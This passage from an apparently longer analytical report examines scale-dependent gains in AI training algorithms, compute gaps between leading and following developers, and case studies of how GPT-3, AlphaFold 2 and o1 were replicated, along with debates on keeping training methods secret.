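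The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its advantage grew about fourfold as compute rose 30-fold, or roughly 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In a revised version of the paper, which includes larger LSTMs, the advantage at the same two levels of loss is 7.9× and 29×.

Most later refinements of the Transformer showed no such growth. The team built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four of them: the activation function, the form and placement of normalisation, the representation of word order, and the learning rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from separate tests predicted that the modern version would be about 3.6 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.3 times as efficient. The two versions improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so a small project gets about the same modest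 gain from these refinements as a large one.

The other scale-dependent change was a rule for spending compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. The two rules give similar results for small runs but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the first rule and then adopted the second.

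The revised paper combines these pieces to estimate the total gain over the LSTM at a compute level of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Grows with scale? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | yes | small experiments, extrapolated |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | yes | calculation |
| Later refinements and mixture of experts | about 2.6× | treated as constant | small experiments and earlier studies |
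| All together | 3,360× | | |

These gains multiply, so they are compared on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88%, of the reconstructed total.

The weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves must be extended by more than five orders of magnitude to reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the advantage grows 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, it grows about 119-fold over five such increases. If it only doubles each time, it grows 32-fold. The paper's two versions illustrate this sensitivity, since the gain attributed to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers fell from 725× to 352× even though the advantage measured in the experiments rose slightly.

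Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the way gains from new methods depend on scale might change with scale. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. Earlier work on speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

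### What a small budget gets

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the study to compare a growing compute budget with a fixed one. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM improved 21,400-fold for a developer whose compute grew along with the frontier, doubling every 7 months. It improved only 155-fold for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling every 13 months.

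Even 155× overstates what a small project can expect today, because nearly all of it comes from the Transformer, which everyone now uses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps 10×. A group that starts with a Transformer and a small fixed budget can hope for roughly 10× from another seven or eight years of similar refinements, or more if someone finds a new design as important as the Transformer.

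Mixture of experts may also benefit large projects more than small ones. Models with this design, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2×. Forethought cites one later paper that estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

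Better data is the best reason to think small projects gain more than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its effect, and in Patel and Han's small runs it saved more compute than newer model designs did. Patel and Han suspect that filtering data matters less at scale, and some evidence supports this. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that leaving the data unfiltered works best with enough compute.

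New methods have tended to favour large runs, but that may not continue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were working on large runs. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Rewards can reinforce a solution only if the model sometimes finds it, so a very weak model may learn little. Forethought reports that the performance of small models levels off well below that of larger ones. It thinks the gain probably depends on scale, but no one has published a curve showing how the saving changes with compute.

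Scale-dependent methods are also harder for a small project to discover than to copy. A researcher who tested the Transformer only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a sixfold gain and missed the much larger one at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a University of Chicago team's finding that larger advances have usually needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small project can skip those tests once a rich developer has published the result. It can also benefit from an imperfect copy. If a method is a thousand times better at full size, a crude version that loses nine-tenths of the benefit is still a hundred times better.

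Only followers that can afford a large run get these gains. Some proposals for international agreements would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and their drafters worry that better methods would weaken the cap by a factor of 3 every year. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on growing compute, methods would weaken a fixed cap more slowly than that. Better data and distillation would still weaken it.

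### Comparing 809 models

Experiments on tiny models can't show how much developers have gained in practice. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. The authors added well-known closed models where they could, and left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

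For each model they took its score s on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy therefore follows an S-shaped curve, in which extra compute adds little near 0% or 100%. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log odds, which raises a model's accuracy from 50% to about 69%. The period effect measures progress shared by all developers, the developer effect measures how much better or worse one company does than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

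Dividing any effect by 0.79 shows how much compute it is worth. The period from July 2024 to March 2025 has an effect of 0.69 relative to the period from October 2022 to September 2023, so shared progress was worth

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute. The effect for the period in between was already 0.70. This doesn't look like steady yearly improvement, and turning 7.5× into an annual rate would give it more precision than it has.

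Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. The authors call this advantage a company's "secret sauce", which can include better data, better engineering or the use of a stronger model as a teacher. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study provides the least information about the companies whose secrets would matter most at the frontier. Efficiency also varied within companies. With period and developer accounted for, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

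Compute alone explained 32% of the variation in scores across the full set of models, and 47% was specific to individual models. Among the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They also trace how the record score rose and how the smallest model able to score above 15% shrank. Contributions are in log-odds, and rounding affects the totals.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
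|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute rose about 5,000-fold. In the second, the score barely changed, from 16.6% to 18.0%, while compute fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally to that reduction. Including small developers raises the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold, but the paper gives no breakdown of that figure.

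Both comparisons probably exaggerate. Llama 2 wasn't at the frontier when it came out in 2023, because four months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was stronger and used far more compute. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate, and Kaplan's remarks about Anthropic's models suggest that such estimates tend to be too high. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still the largest in the column. Dropping the models with the most speculative compute figures also left the overall pattern intact.

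However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs. The compute figure leaves out the training of the original model, so a project without access to such a model couldn't have repeated the result with so little compute. A score of 15% on MMLU-Pro is also an easy target, so a 50-fold saving in reaching it is weak evidence of how far anyone can shrink a model that is expert in biology or hacking.

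### Why compute leads at the frontier and methods lead below it

One half of the study covers the frontier, where both compute and methods can change, and the other holds the score fixed. At the frontier, if compute grows 5,000-fold and methods are worth 7.5×, compute supplies 3.7 of the total 4.6 orders of magnitude, or about 80%. When the score is fixed, compute can only fall if something else improves, so any saving must come from methods, data or the choice of model. A follower therefore uses less compute to reach the same score with an improvement that a leader would use to build a better model.

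Selection adds to the contrast, because the smallest model to reach a given score is the most efficient of hundreds, and some of those are 41 times as efficient as others from the same company. If its developer publishes the weights, that one model is enough to spread the capability, but a project that has to train its own model can't count on producing one as efficient.

Researchers still disagree about how much frontier progress comes from compute and how much from methods and data. Ho and colleagues credited methods and data with slightly more than half of the rise in frontier capability, and Kaplan gives them the main role. Mertens and colleagues cover an earlier period and leave out reasoning models, and including those models made frontier progress look less dependent on compute. Compute clearly mattered a great deal up to early 2025, but attributing 80 to 90% of progress to it is probably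 too high for the models of 2026.

### Can a follower make up a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies outspent by that much probably can't compete at the frontier, because a method that makes both sides twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A follower therefore needs advantages that the leader doesn't share.

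Small projects that follow the leaders may be more inventive, because scarcity encourages them to look for savings and a failed experiment costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek, for example, developed an efficient form of attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates words to one another, and a cheaper method of reinforcement learning. But rich laboratories can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for prices, the OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are still about twice as high. Rich laboratories have also produced major advances, with OpenAI and Google developing scaling laws, modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

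Smaller projects may also gain by copying the leaders, but leaders copy too, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. It doubts that such an effect could make up for having a tenth of the compute, though market value is a poor proxy for compute. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

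Spending on experiments supports this scepticism. AI companies use most of their research compute on experiments, and only a minority on the final training runs of released models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments, although followers should spend mainly on final runs if copying removed the need to search. Some of this spending may go towards their own inventions rather than copying, but it does suggest that a published method still needs a lot of testing before a team can use it.

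Suppose a leader uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on the final run. A follower with 10 units in total could do the same final run only if it needed no experiments. If copying cuts the experiments to 20 units, the follower needs 30 units, three times what it has. A further threefold saving, from distillation or better data, would close the gap for this one model.

The follower would still be late. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, even for a team that knows the method on the day the leader releases its model. A team that has to work out missing details takes longer, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Extra ingenuity can't reduce the delay below those three months, but a team that can download existing weights instead of training a new model avoids it.

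### Evidence that less compute can be enough

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case against the sceptical view. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. On those figures, DeepSeek made up a tenfold gap in compute, the kind that Epoch AI considers too large to make up. However, the estimate for o1 is speculative, since it rests on the assumptions that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Reasoning models were also an unusually large advance that a follower could adopt in one step, and Epoch AI accepts that another breakthrough of this size could let followers compete again.

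Developers behind the frontier have kept up for longer than a single breakthrough would explain. As of April 2026, the gap between Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not widened much, and in late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind the frontier. This was the case even though Chinese companies earned far less. Wu and Ho (2026), in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

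Epoch AI explains the steady lag by a steady ratio of compute. If both sides' budgets grow at the same rate, the follower stays about the same time behind without ever matching the leader's spending. On this view, the Chinese results show that a follower can keep pace with less compute, but not that it can overtake. If the lag stayed small while the compute ratio grew, the results would be strong evidence against the argument. The ratio could grow soon, because American companies are building much larger data centres and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research.

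A project that can't compete at the frontier can still reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. With equal access to methods and constant budgets, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches that level 12 months after the leader if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and about 25 months after if it falls threefold. The delay is longer if some methods save less compute in small runs and the follower's runs are too small to get the full saving. Data, distillation or an unusually efficient model can shorten it.

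## Rebuilding a known AI result from papers, hints and leaks

The delays of 12 and 25 months are for a leader and follower that have the same methods. In practice the leader publishes only part of what it knows, and the follower has to work out the rest. In the best-documented cases, a capable team did this within months. Whether the follower had enough chips and had decided to try mattered more than how much the leader had disclosed.

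### From a description to a working model

A team that has only read about a result first separates what it knows from what it must guess. A paper on a language model may give the number of layers and the learning rate but leave out the software that spreads the model over many chips. A conference talk may give only an outline. For each gap, the team lists plausible choices and tries them on small models, which take little compute to train. It collects data similar to the original's and writes or adapts the training code. Then it repeats its tests on larger models, because settings that suit a small model can make a large one unstable. AI agents now do some of this work.

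After the final run, the team compares its scores with the published ones. If its scores are lower, the cause may be the data, the code or a wrong guess about the method, and the scores alone don't show which. A team needs tacit knowledge most when it is looking for the cause.

Simply learning that a method works can persuade a laboratory to try it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. If the laboratory puts the chance of success at 20%, the expected return is $6 million, so it turns the project down. After a rival announces success, the laboratory may raise its estimate to 80%. That raises the expected return to $24 million, and the project goes ahead.

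The news also affects when a team gives up. Suppose researchers think an idea has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound idea has a 30% chance of working at each attempt. After three failures, the probability that the idea is sound has fallen to

0.5 × 0.7³ / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5) ≈ 26%

After three failures, a team that doesn't know whether the idea works has a 26% chance that it does, and a 30% chance of success on the next attempt if so. Its fourth attempt therefore has about an 8% chance of working, and most teams would move on. A team that knows the idea has worked elsewhere still has a 30% chance, and can take its failures as evidence of its own mistakes.

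### How other developers caught up with GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces what happened after GPT-3. Cottier worked on it for about 500 hours, consulted about 30 experts, and studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required that a model predict text, use all its parameters for every token, and have taken at least 10²³ FLOP to train. The other two were clearly weaker but interested him for other reasons.

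OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. Seven months later, in December 2020, DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, but outsiders didn't learn of it until December 2021. The South Korean internet company Naver was the first developer after OpenAI to announce a model of similar scale, in May 2021. By spring 2022, developers other than OpenAI had made at least nine GPT-3-like models. All nine deliberately differed from GPT-3 in some way, such as size, language or training recipe, and none of their developers made the weights widely available.

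Meta released the first explicit replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developer had trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just qualified, averaging about 2% below GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks. Users complained that it was much worse in practice. In January 2023, Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3 and that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication.

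The lag is longer if the model must be uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download immediately. In November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had yet released such a model.

Cottier found only one other explicit attempt, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, and it fell short. According to its own account, *EleutherAI* (2022), the group formed in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group released four models of increasing size, each the largest public English model of its kind at the time. The last, GPT-NeoX-20B, appeared in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Cottier's estimates of its training compute range from a sixth to a third of GPT-3's.

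EleutherAI ran out of chips while it still had ideas to try. The cloud company CoreWeave let the group use its machines for free, but CoreWeave had a limited budget and chips were scarce. The main developer of EleutherAI's model estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team already had the skill to match GPT-3. Cottier thought this was overconfident because the team had never dealt with the problems of a training run that large, but he still put the chance above 20%.

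Compute was also the main obstacle across Cottier's cases, followed by expertise. More of one can partly make up for less of the other. He estimated that only three to seven laboratories in the world then had the skills and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failed runs and less efficient training, so four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough.

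Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier judges that they lacked only the insight into how useful models like GPT-3 were and how predictable the benefits of size were. Publication alone did not spread that insight widely. OpenAI had deliberately kept the GPT-3 paper dull, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1 to 2% of the peak they reached in late July, after early users had posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working code. Cottier ranks this publicity as the factor that most sped up other projects, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software.

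### Cheaper chips or shared knowledge

Meta spent far less on its replication than OpenAI had spent on the original.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost of whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are Cottier's 90% intervals. His central figure for GPT-3's final run is well above the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues used. He estimated total costs by assuming that experiments and failed runs multiply the cost of the final run by about the same factor in any such project. The fall in total cost is therefore not evidence that copying spared Meta any experiments, though it probably did.

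The central estimates for the final run differ by a factor of seven. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chip, while Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent. The A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, 2.5 times the V100's 125 trillion. It also has more than twice the memory, so a model fits on fewer chips. Cottier estimates the combined advantage at up to sixfold.

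If the new chips were six times as efficient, everything else made the run only about 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.2 times cheaper. If they were only 2.5 times as efficient, matching their advantage in raw speed, other causes account for a factor of 7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8. Shared knowledge is the most obvious of these causes. OPT-175B's chips reportedly ran at 47% of their top speed, against 21% for GPT-3's. Part of this improvement came from the larger memory, and part probably came from better public software, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which Meta used. Hardware therefore supplied about half of the saving or more, on a logarithmic scale. The uncertainty about GPT-3's cost is larger than the uncertainty about hardware's share, since it allows a total fall of anywhere from threefold to nineteenfold.

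A larger saving from shared knowledge came too late for Meta. In March 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Cottier calculated that a model with the same expected loss as GPT-3 would need only 15 billion parameters if it trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a third of what GPT-3 used, and it requires no better chips. The smaller model is also easier to train because engineers have to spread it over fewer machines. An amateur group that couldn't have copied GPT-3 in early 2022 could plausibly have matched it soon afterwards by training the smaller model instead.

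### What each disclosure saved, and what delay cost

Developers disclosed the architecture, training process and settings in all of Cottier's case studies, but they published code, data and weights much less often. He estimated that knowing all the settings of a GPT-3-like model saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it (90% range 1 to 20%). EleutherAI took its settings largely from the GPT-3 paper, which he estimated shortened its project by a month (range zero to three months). Elsewhere in the study he put the time saved at two weeks, which indicates how rough these estimates are.

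Secrecy about code and data mostly slowed the weaker team, EleutherAI. The lack of open training code delayed it by an estimated two months (one to six months) but delayed Meta by only two weeks (one to six weeks), because Meta had more engineers. The lack of ready-made data delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks.

Cottier also asked what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the earlier one on scaling laws, which showed how predictably loss falls as models and training runs grow. His answer was that another developer would have needed about 6 months (90% range 1 to 18) to find either the scaling laws or a model as capable. To reach it, he first estimated how far GPT-3 had come ahead of schedule. Average trends in training compute pointed to a model of its size 25 months later. A looser reading of those trends, which allowed for unusually large projects,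 pointed to 2 months. One researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year. He weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then cut the figure to 6 months, because the leading laboratories were already becoming interested in large language models and one former Google engineer had not found GPT-3's size surprising. The weights and the final cut are his own judgements, so the estimate is an informed guess. It applies only to laboratories that could already afford such a model.

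OpenAI and DeepMind both held back their papers, apparently to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. He thinks the delays significantly slowed others but did not calculate by how much.

His 6-month figure suggests a limit on how much secrecy can slow the field. If someone else would have made the same discovery in six months, hiding it for four months slows the field by at most four, and hiding it for nine slows it by about six. Hiding Gopher probably slowed the field by less than this limit, because GPT-3 had already shown that large models were worth building, and DeepMind mainly withheld what it had learned about training them.

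### The academic copy of AlphaFold 2

Two other replications were faster, though their makers had less published material to work from. On November 30, 2020, DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 had won CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. Minkyung Baek was a researcher in the University of Washington group that had made the second-best entry. She felt both excitement and dread at the news, as if she had lost her job, according to Endpoints News' *They have shown that this is not some impossible thing*.

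DeepMind described its method at the conference only in outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from this description:

- start from the raw sequences of related proteins, not from statistics calculated from them
- use attention to relate parts of a protein that are far apart in the sequence
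- pass information back and forth between a sequence track and a track for the distances between parts
- adjust the positions of atoms directly, with a network that treats a rotated protein as the same protein
- train all stages together, judging them by the final positions

The group did not have the exact architecture, the training objectives or the smaller tricks. It tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network and first found a two-track design that did considerably better than the group's own contest entry. It then added a third track for positions in space. This version, called RoseTTAFold, worked best. The chips had too little memory for whole large proteins, so the group trained on fragments.

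By May 15, 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a public testing service was already scoring RoseTTAFold, which was modeled on it. The RoseTTAFold paper appeared on July 15, the same day DeepMind published its own paper and released its code. Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here* said that the main text of DeepMind's paper added little to what specialists had known for months, but that the supplementary description was painstaking and the released code was complete.

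RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that its average score on the contest's proteins was about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. It was still accurate enough to be useful. Baek and colleagues used it to solve four protein structures from X-ray data after earlier attempts had failed. Models from the group's older program failed on all four.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹. The figure for AlphaFold 2 is some 30 times what Pilz and colleagues gave for AlphaFold, and the one for RoseTTAFold depends on an assumption about speed. The group used 64 V100 chips for four weeks, and Epoch assumes they ran at 30% of their top speed. With the 125 trillion operations a second that Cottier gives for this chip, the result would be

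64 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (2.42 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about four times Epoch's figure, which implies a top speed of only about 30 trillion. We can't tell from these numbers which system used more compute. Even the higher estimate is only about a fiftieth of the compute used for GPT-3, which helps explain why a university group could manage this replication when none had replicated GPT-3 on its own.

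### The models that followed o1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems step by step, and that results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It kept the details of its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but anyone could test o1 and compare its answers with their own model's.

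DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, four months later. Most of R1's estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of o1's total, had gone into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek needed this model for its own products anyway. To turn it into a reasoning model, the company had to find and run a working recipe for reinforcement learning, a much smaller job than training GPT-3 again. It may also have used other models' outputs. The often-quoted $5.6 million for V3's training covers only the final run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, so DeepSeek was a fast follower, but a well-funded one.

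Anthropic may have been faster still. Epoch AI says it heard a rumour that the company rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and finds it believable. Anthropic announced its reasoning feature on February 24, 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is true, dating the replication by that announcement would overestimate the time it took by a factor of about ten.

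| Original | What outsiders had | Follower | Time to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method and settings | Gopher | 7 months | Better |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method and settings, later also open tools | OPT-175B | 23 months | About 2% lower on benchmarks, worse in use |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Five ideas from a conference | RoseTTAFold | 5½ months to public tests | About 80% against 90% |
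| o1, September 2024 | General approach and a model to test | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Close on some benchmarks |

More disclosure didn't guarantee a faster copy. The explicit replication of GPT-3 took longest, although OpenAI had described its method in the most detail. This may be because it needed the largest new training run relative to what followers could afford at the time, but with so few cases, other explanations are possible.

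### Methods that nobody publishes

Leading developers have become more secretive since GPT-3, as Cottier expected (he gave it a 70% chance), but their methods still spread. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, as when OpenAI staff moved to the French developer Mistral. They also talk to researchers at other companies, and people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew DeepMind's Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it.

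Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a workshop and interviews with 20 experts to examine how to protect such methods in a report for RAND, an American research organisation. A company can lock away trained weights, which are one large file, but a method exists in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. The experts thought it highly feasible for even weak adversaries to obtain methods through leaks from people, some of which happen accidentally in casual conversation or a conference talk. The most valuable methods are not necessarily the hardest to pass on. A custom training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas someone could explain the central idea of the Transformer over the phone.

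Outsiders can also infer some methods from a finished product. The RAND team gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer, while a subtle training trick may not be visible in the product. This fits o1's history. OpenAI had the underlying work by November 2023 and kept it secret for about ten months before release, but for only about four months afterward.

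A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the recipient needs enough compute, data and skilled engineers to apply it. But it can improve every later model the recipient trains. How long this advantage lasts depends on how soon the method becomes outdated or someone else discovers it independently. The RAND report warns that theft could compress years of progress for an adversary, but it deliberately does not estimate the effect of any particular loss.

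In May 2026, the safety organisation Redwood Research published *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders. They ask how far into the future an outsider would have to see to learn as much as an employee of a leading AI company knows today. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers.

The figure measures information that helps to make AI safe, so it would be a mistake to use it as a replication time. Buck considers algorithms and architectures the least important part of what insiders know, since few of them have changed how he thinks about safety, but an engineer at a rival company would care far more about them. Buck also hears rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so someone without his contacts would be further behind.

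Buck and Anders argue more generally that companies have few secrets left, because open-weight models trail closed ones only slightly despite having less compute. In a footnote, they add that developers of open-weight models probably trained them partly on other models' outputs. This weakens the argument considerably, because the models' scores may be closer to the frontier than their developers' methods are.

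Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took nearly the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. He thought that if they kept their methods secret, the advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, far more than the roughly threefold increase in cost he attributed to export controls on chips. He argued that earlier followers had done well because everyone published, and that the laboratories had stopped publishing just as they were inventing what would come after simple scaling, including new uses of reinforcement learning. He also warned that without much better security, the key methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

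The two claims can be put on one scale. Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, so 10× is two years of progress and 100× is four. At Epoch AI's faster rate of 10× a year, they are one and two years. A lead of 2.5 months at that rate is worth

10^(2.5/12) ≈ 1.6

times as much compute. Even allowing for everything Buck's figure leaves out, the difference is large.

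Events since 2024 support Aschenbrenner's claim about the importance of these methods better than his claim about how long they could stay secret. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the kind of breakthrough he had in mind, and it brought a large gain, but a Chinese company published a close match to o1 four months after its release. However, he had predicted a wide gap only if the secrets didn't leak. The gap has stayed narrow, and the secrets may have leaked, others may have rediscovered them, or followers may have made up the difference by training on stronger models' answers. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which of these happened.

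Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between companies, which suggests that private methods matter more than Buck's figure implies, at least outside the leading American laboratories.

Aschenbrenner and the RAND team also differ on how many people must know a secret. He thought that perhaps only dozens of people at any laboratory need the key details of a breakthrough, few enough to make the secret defensible. The RAND team points out that a company often has to share a technique widely among its engineers to use it, and that the strictest protection would change how researchers work, talk and travel. If he is right about the numbers, secrecy could gain a company years with tolerable disruption. Otherwise the company would have to slow its own research considerably to gain the same time.

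### Why replication dates are a loose bound

Meta spent only a small part of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B on replication. Its project took 78 days to produce the finished model, including 33 days for the final training run, and publication followed about four months later. Counting back from publication in May 2022, the project began around October 2021, more than 16 months after the GPT-3 paper. The wait helped somewhat, because chips and public software improved, but 23 months is a poor estimate of how long a well-equipped team would have needed if it had started at once.

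The seven months between the GPT-3 paper and the completion of Gopher understate how long DeepMind took to catch up. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before the paper appeared, and a researcher there told Cottier that GPT-3 only added a push. OpenAI had also finished GPT-3 well before publishing it. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it did so about seven months before, in which case the two models were finished about 14 months apart.

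Most teams that could have copied GPT-3 never tried. Researchers earn more attention for a new result than for a repeated one, and companies want products that differ from their rivals'. Nine GPT-3-like models came before OPT-175B, so several developers could probably have replicated GPT-3 exactly but preferred to build something else. A government or criminal group seeking a specific dangerous capability would not have these reasons to be original, but it might have fewer experts.

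The date of the first replication puts an upper limit on how long one successful team took, if that team started from scratch after hearing of the original result. It doesn't show how much time copying saved, because that requires guessing how long the same team would have taken without the original. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 had brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by 6 months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He gave no such figure for EleutherAI, which might never have existed without GPT-3.

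The public record also understates failures, because unsuccessful teams usually don't publish. EleutherAI's shortfall is well documented only because the group worked in the open. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from 2021 with more parameters than GPT-3, ended up weaker because its developers trained it with far too little compute. Cottier couldn't establish whether they had run out of time or money or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix. A team that tries in private and gives up leaves no public record, so nobody can calculate what share of attempts succeed.

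## How much time copying saved in other technologies

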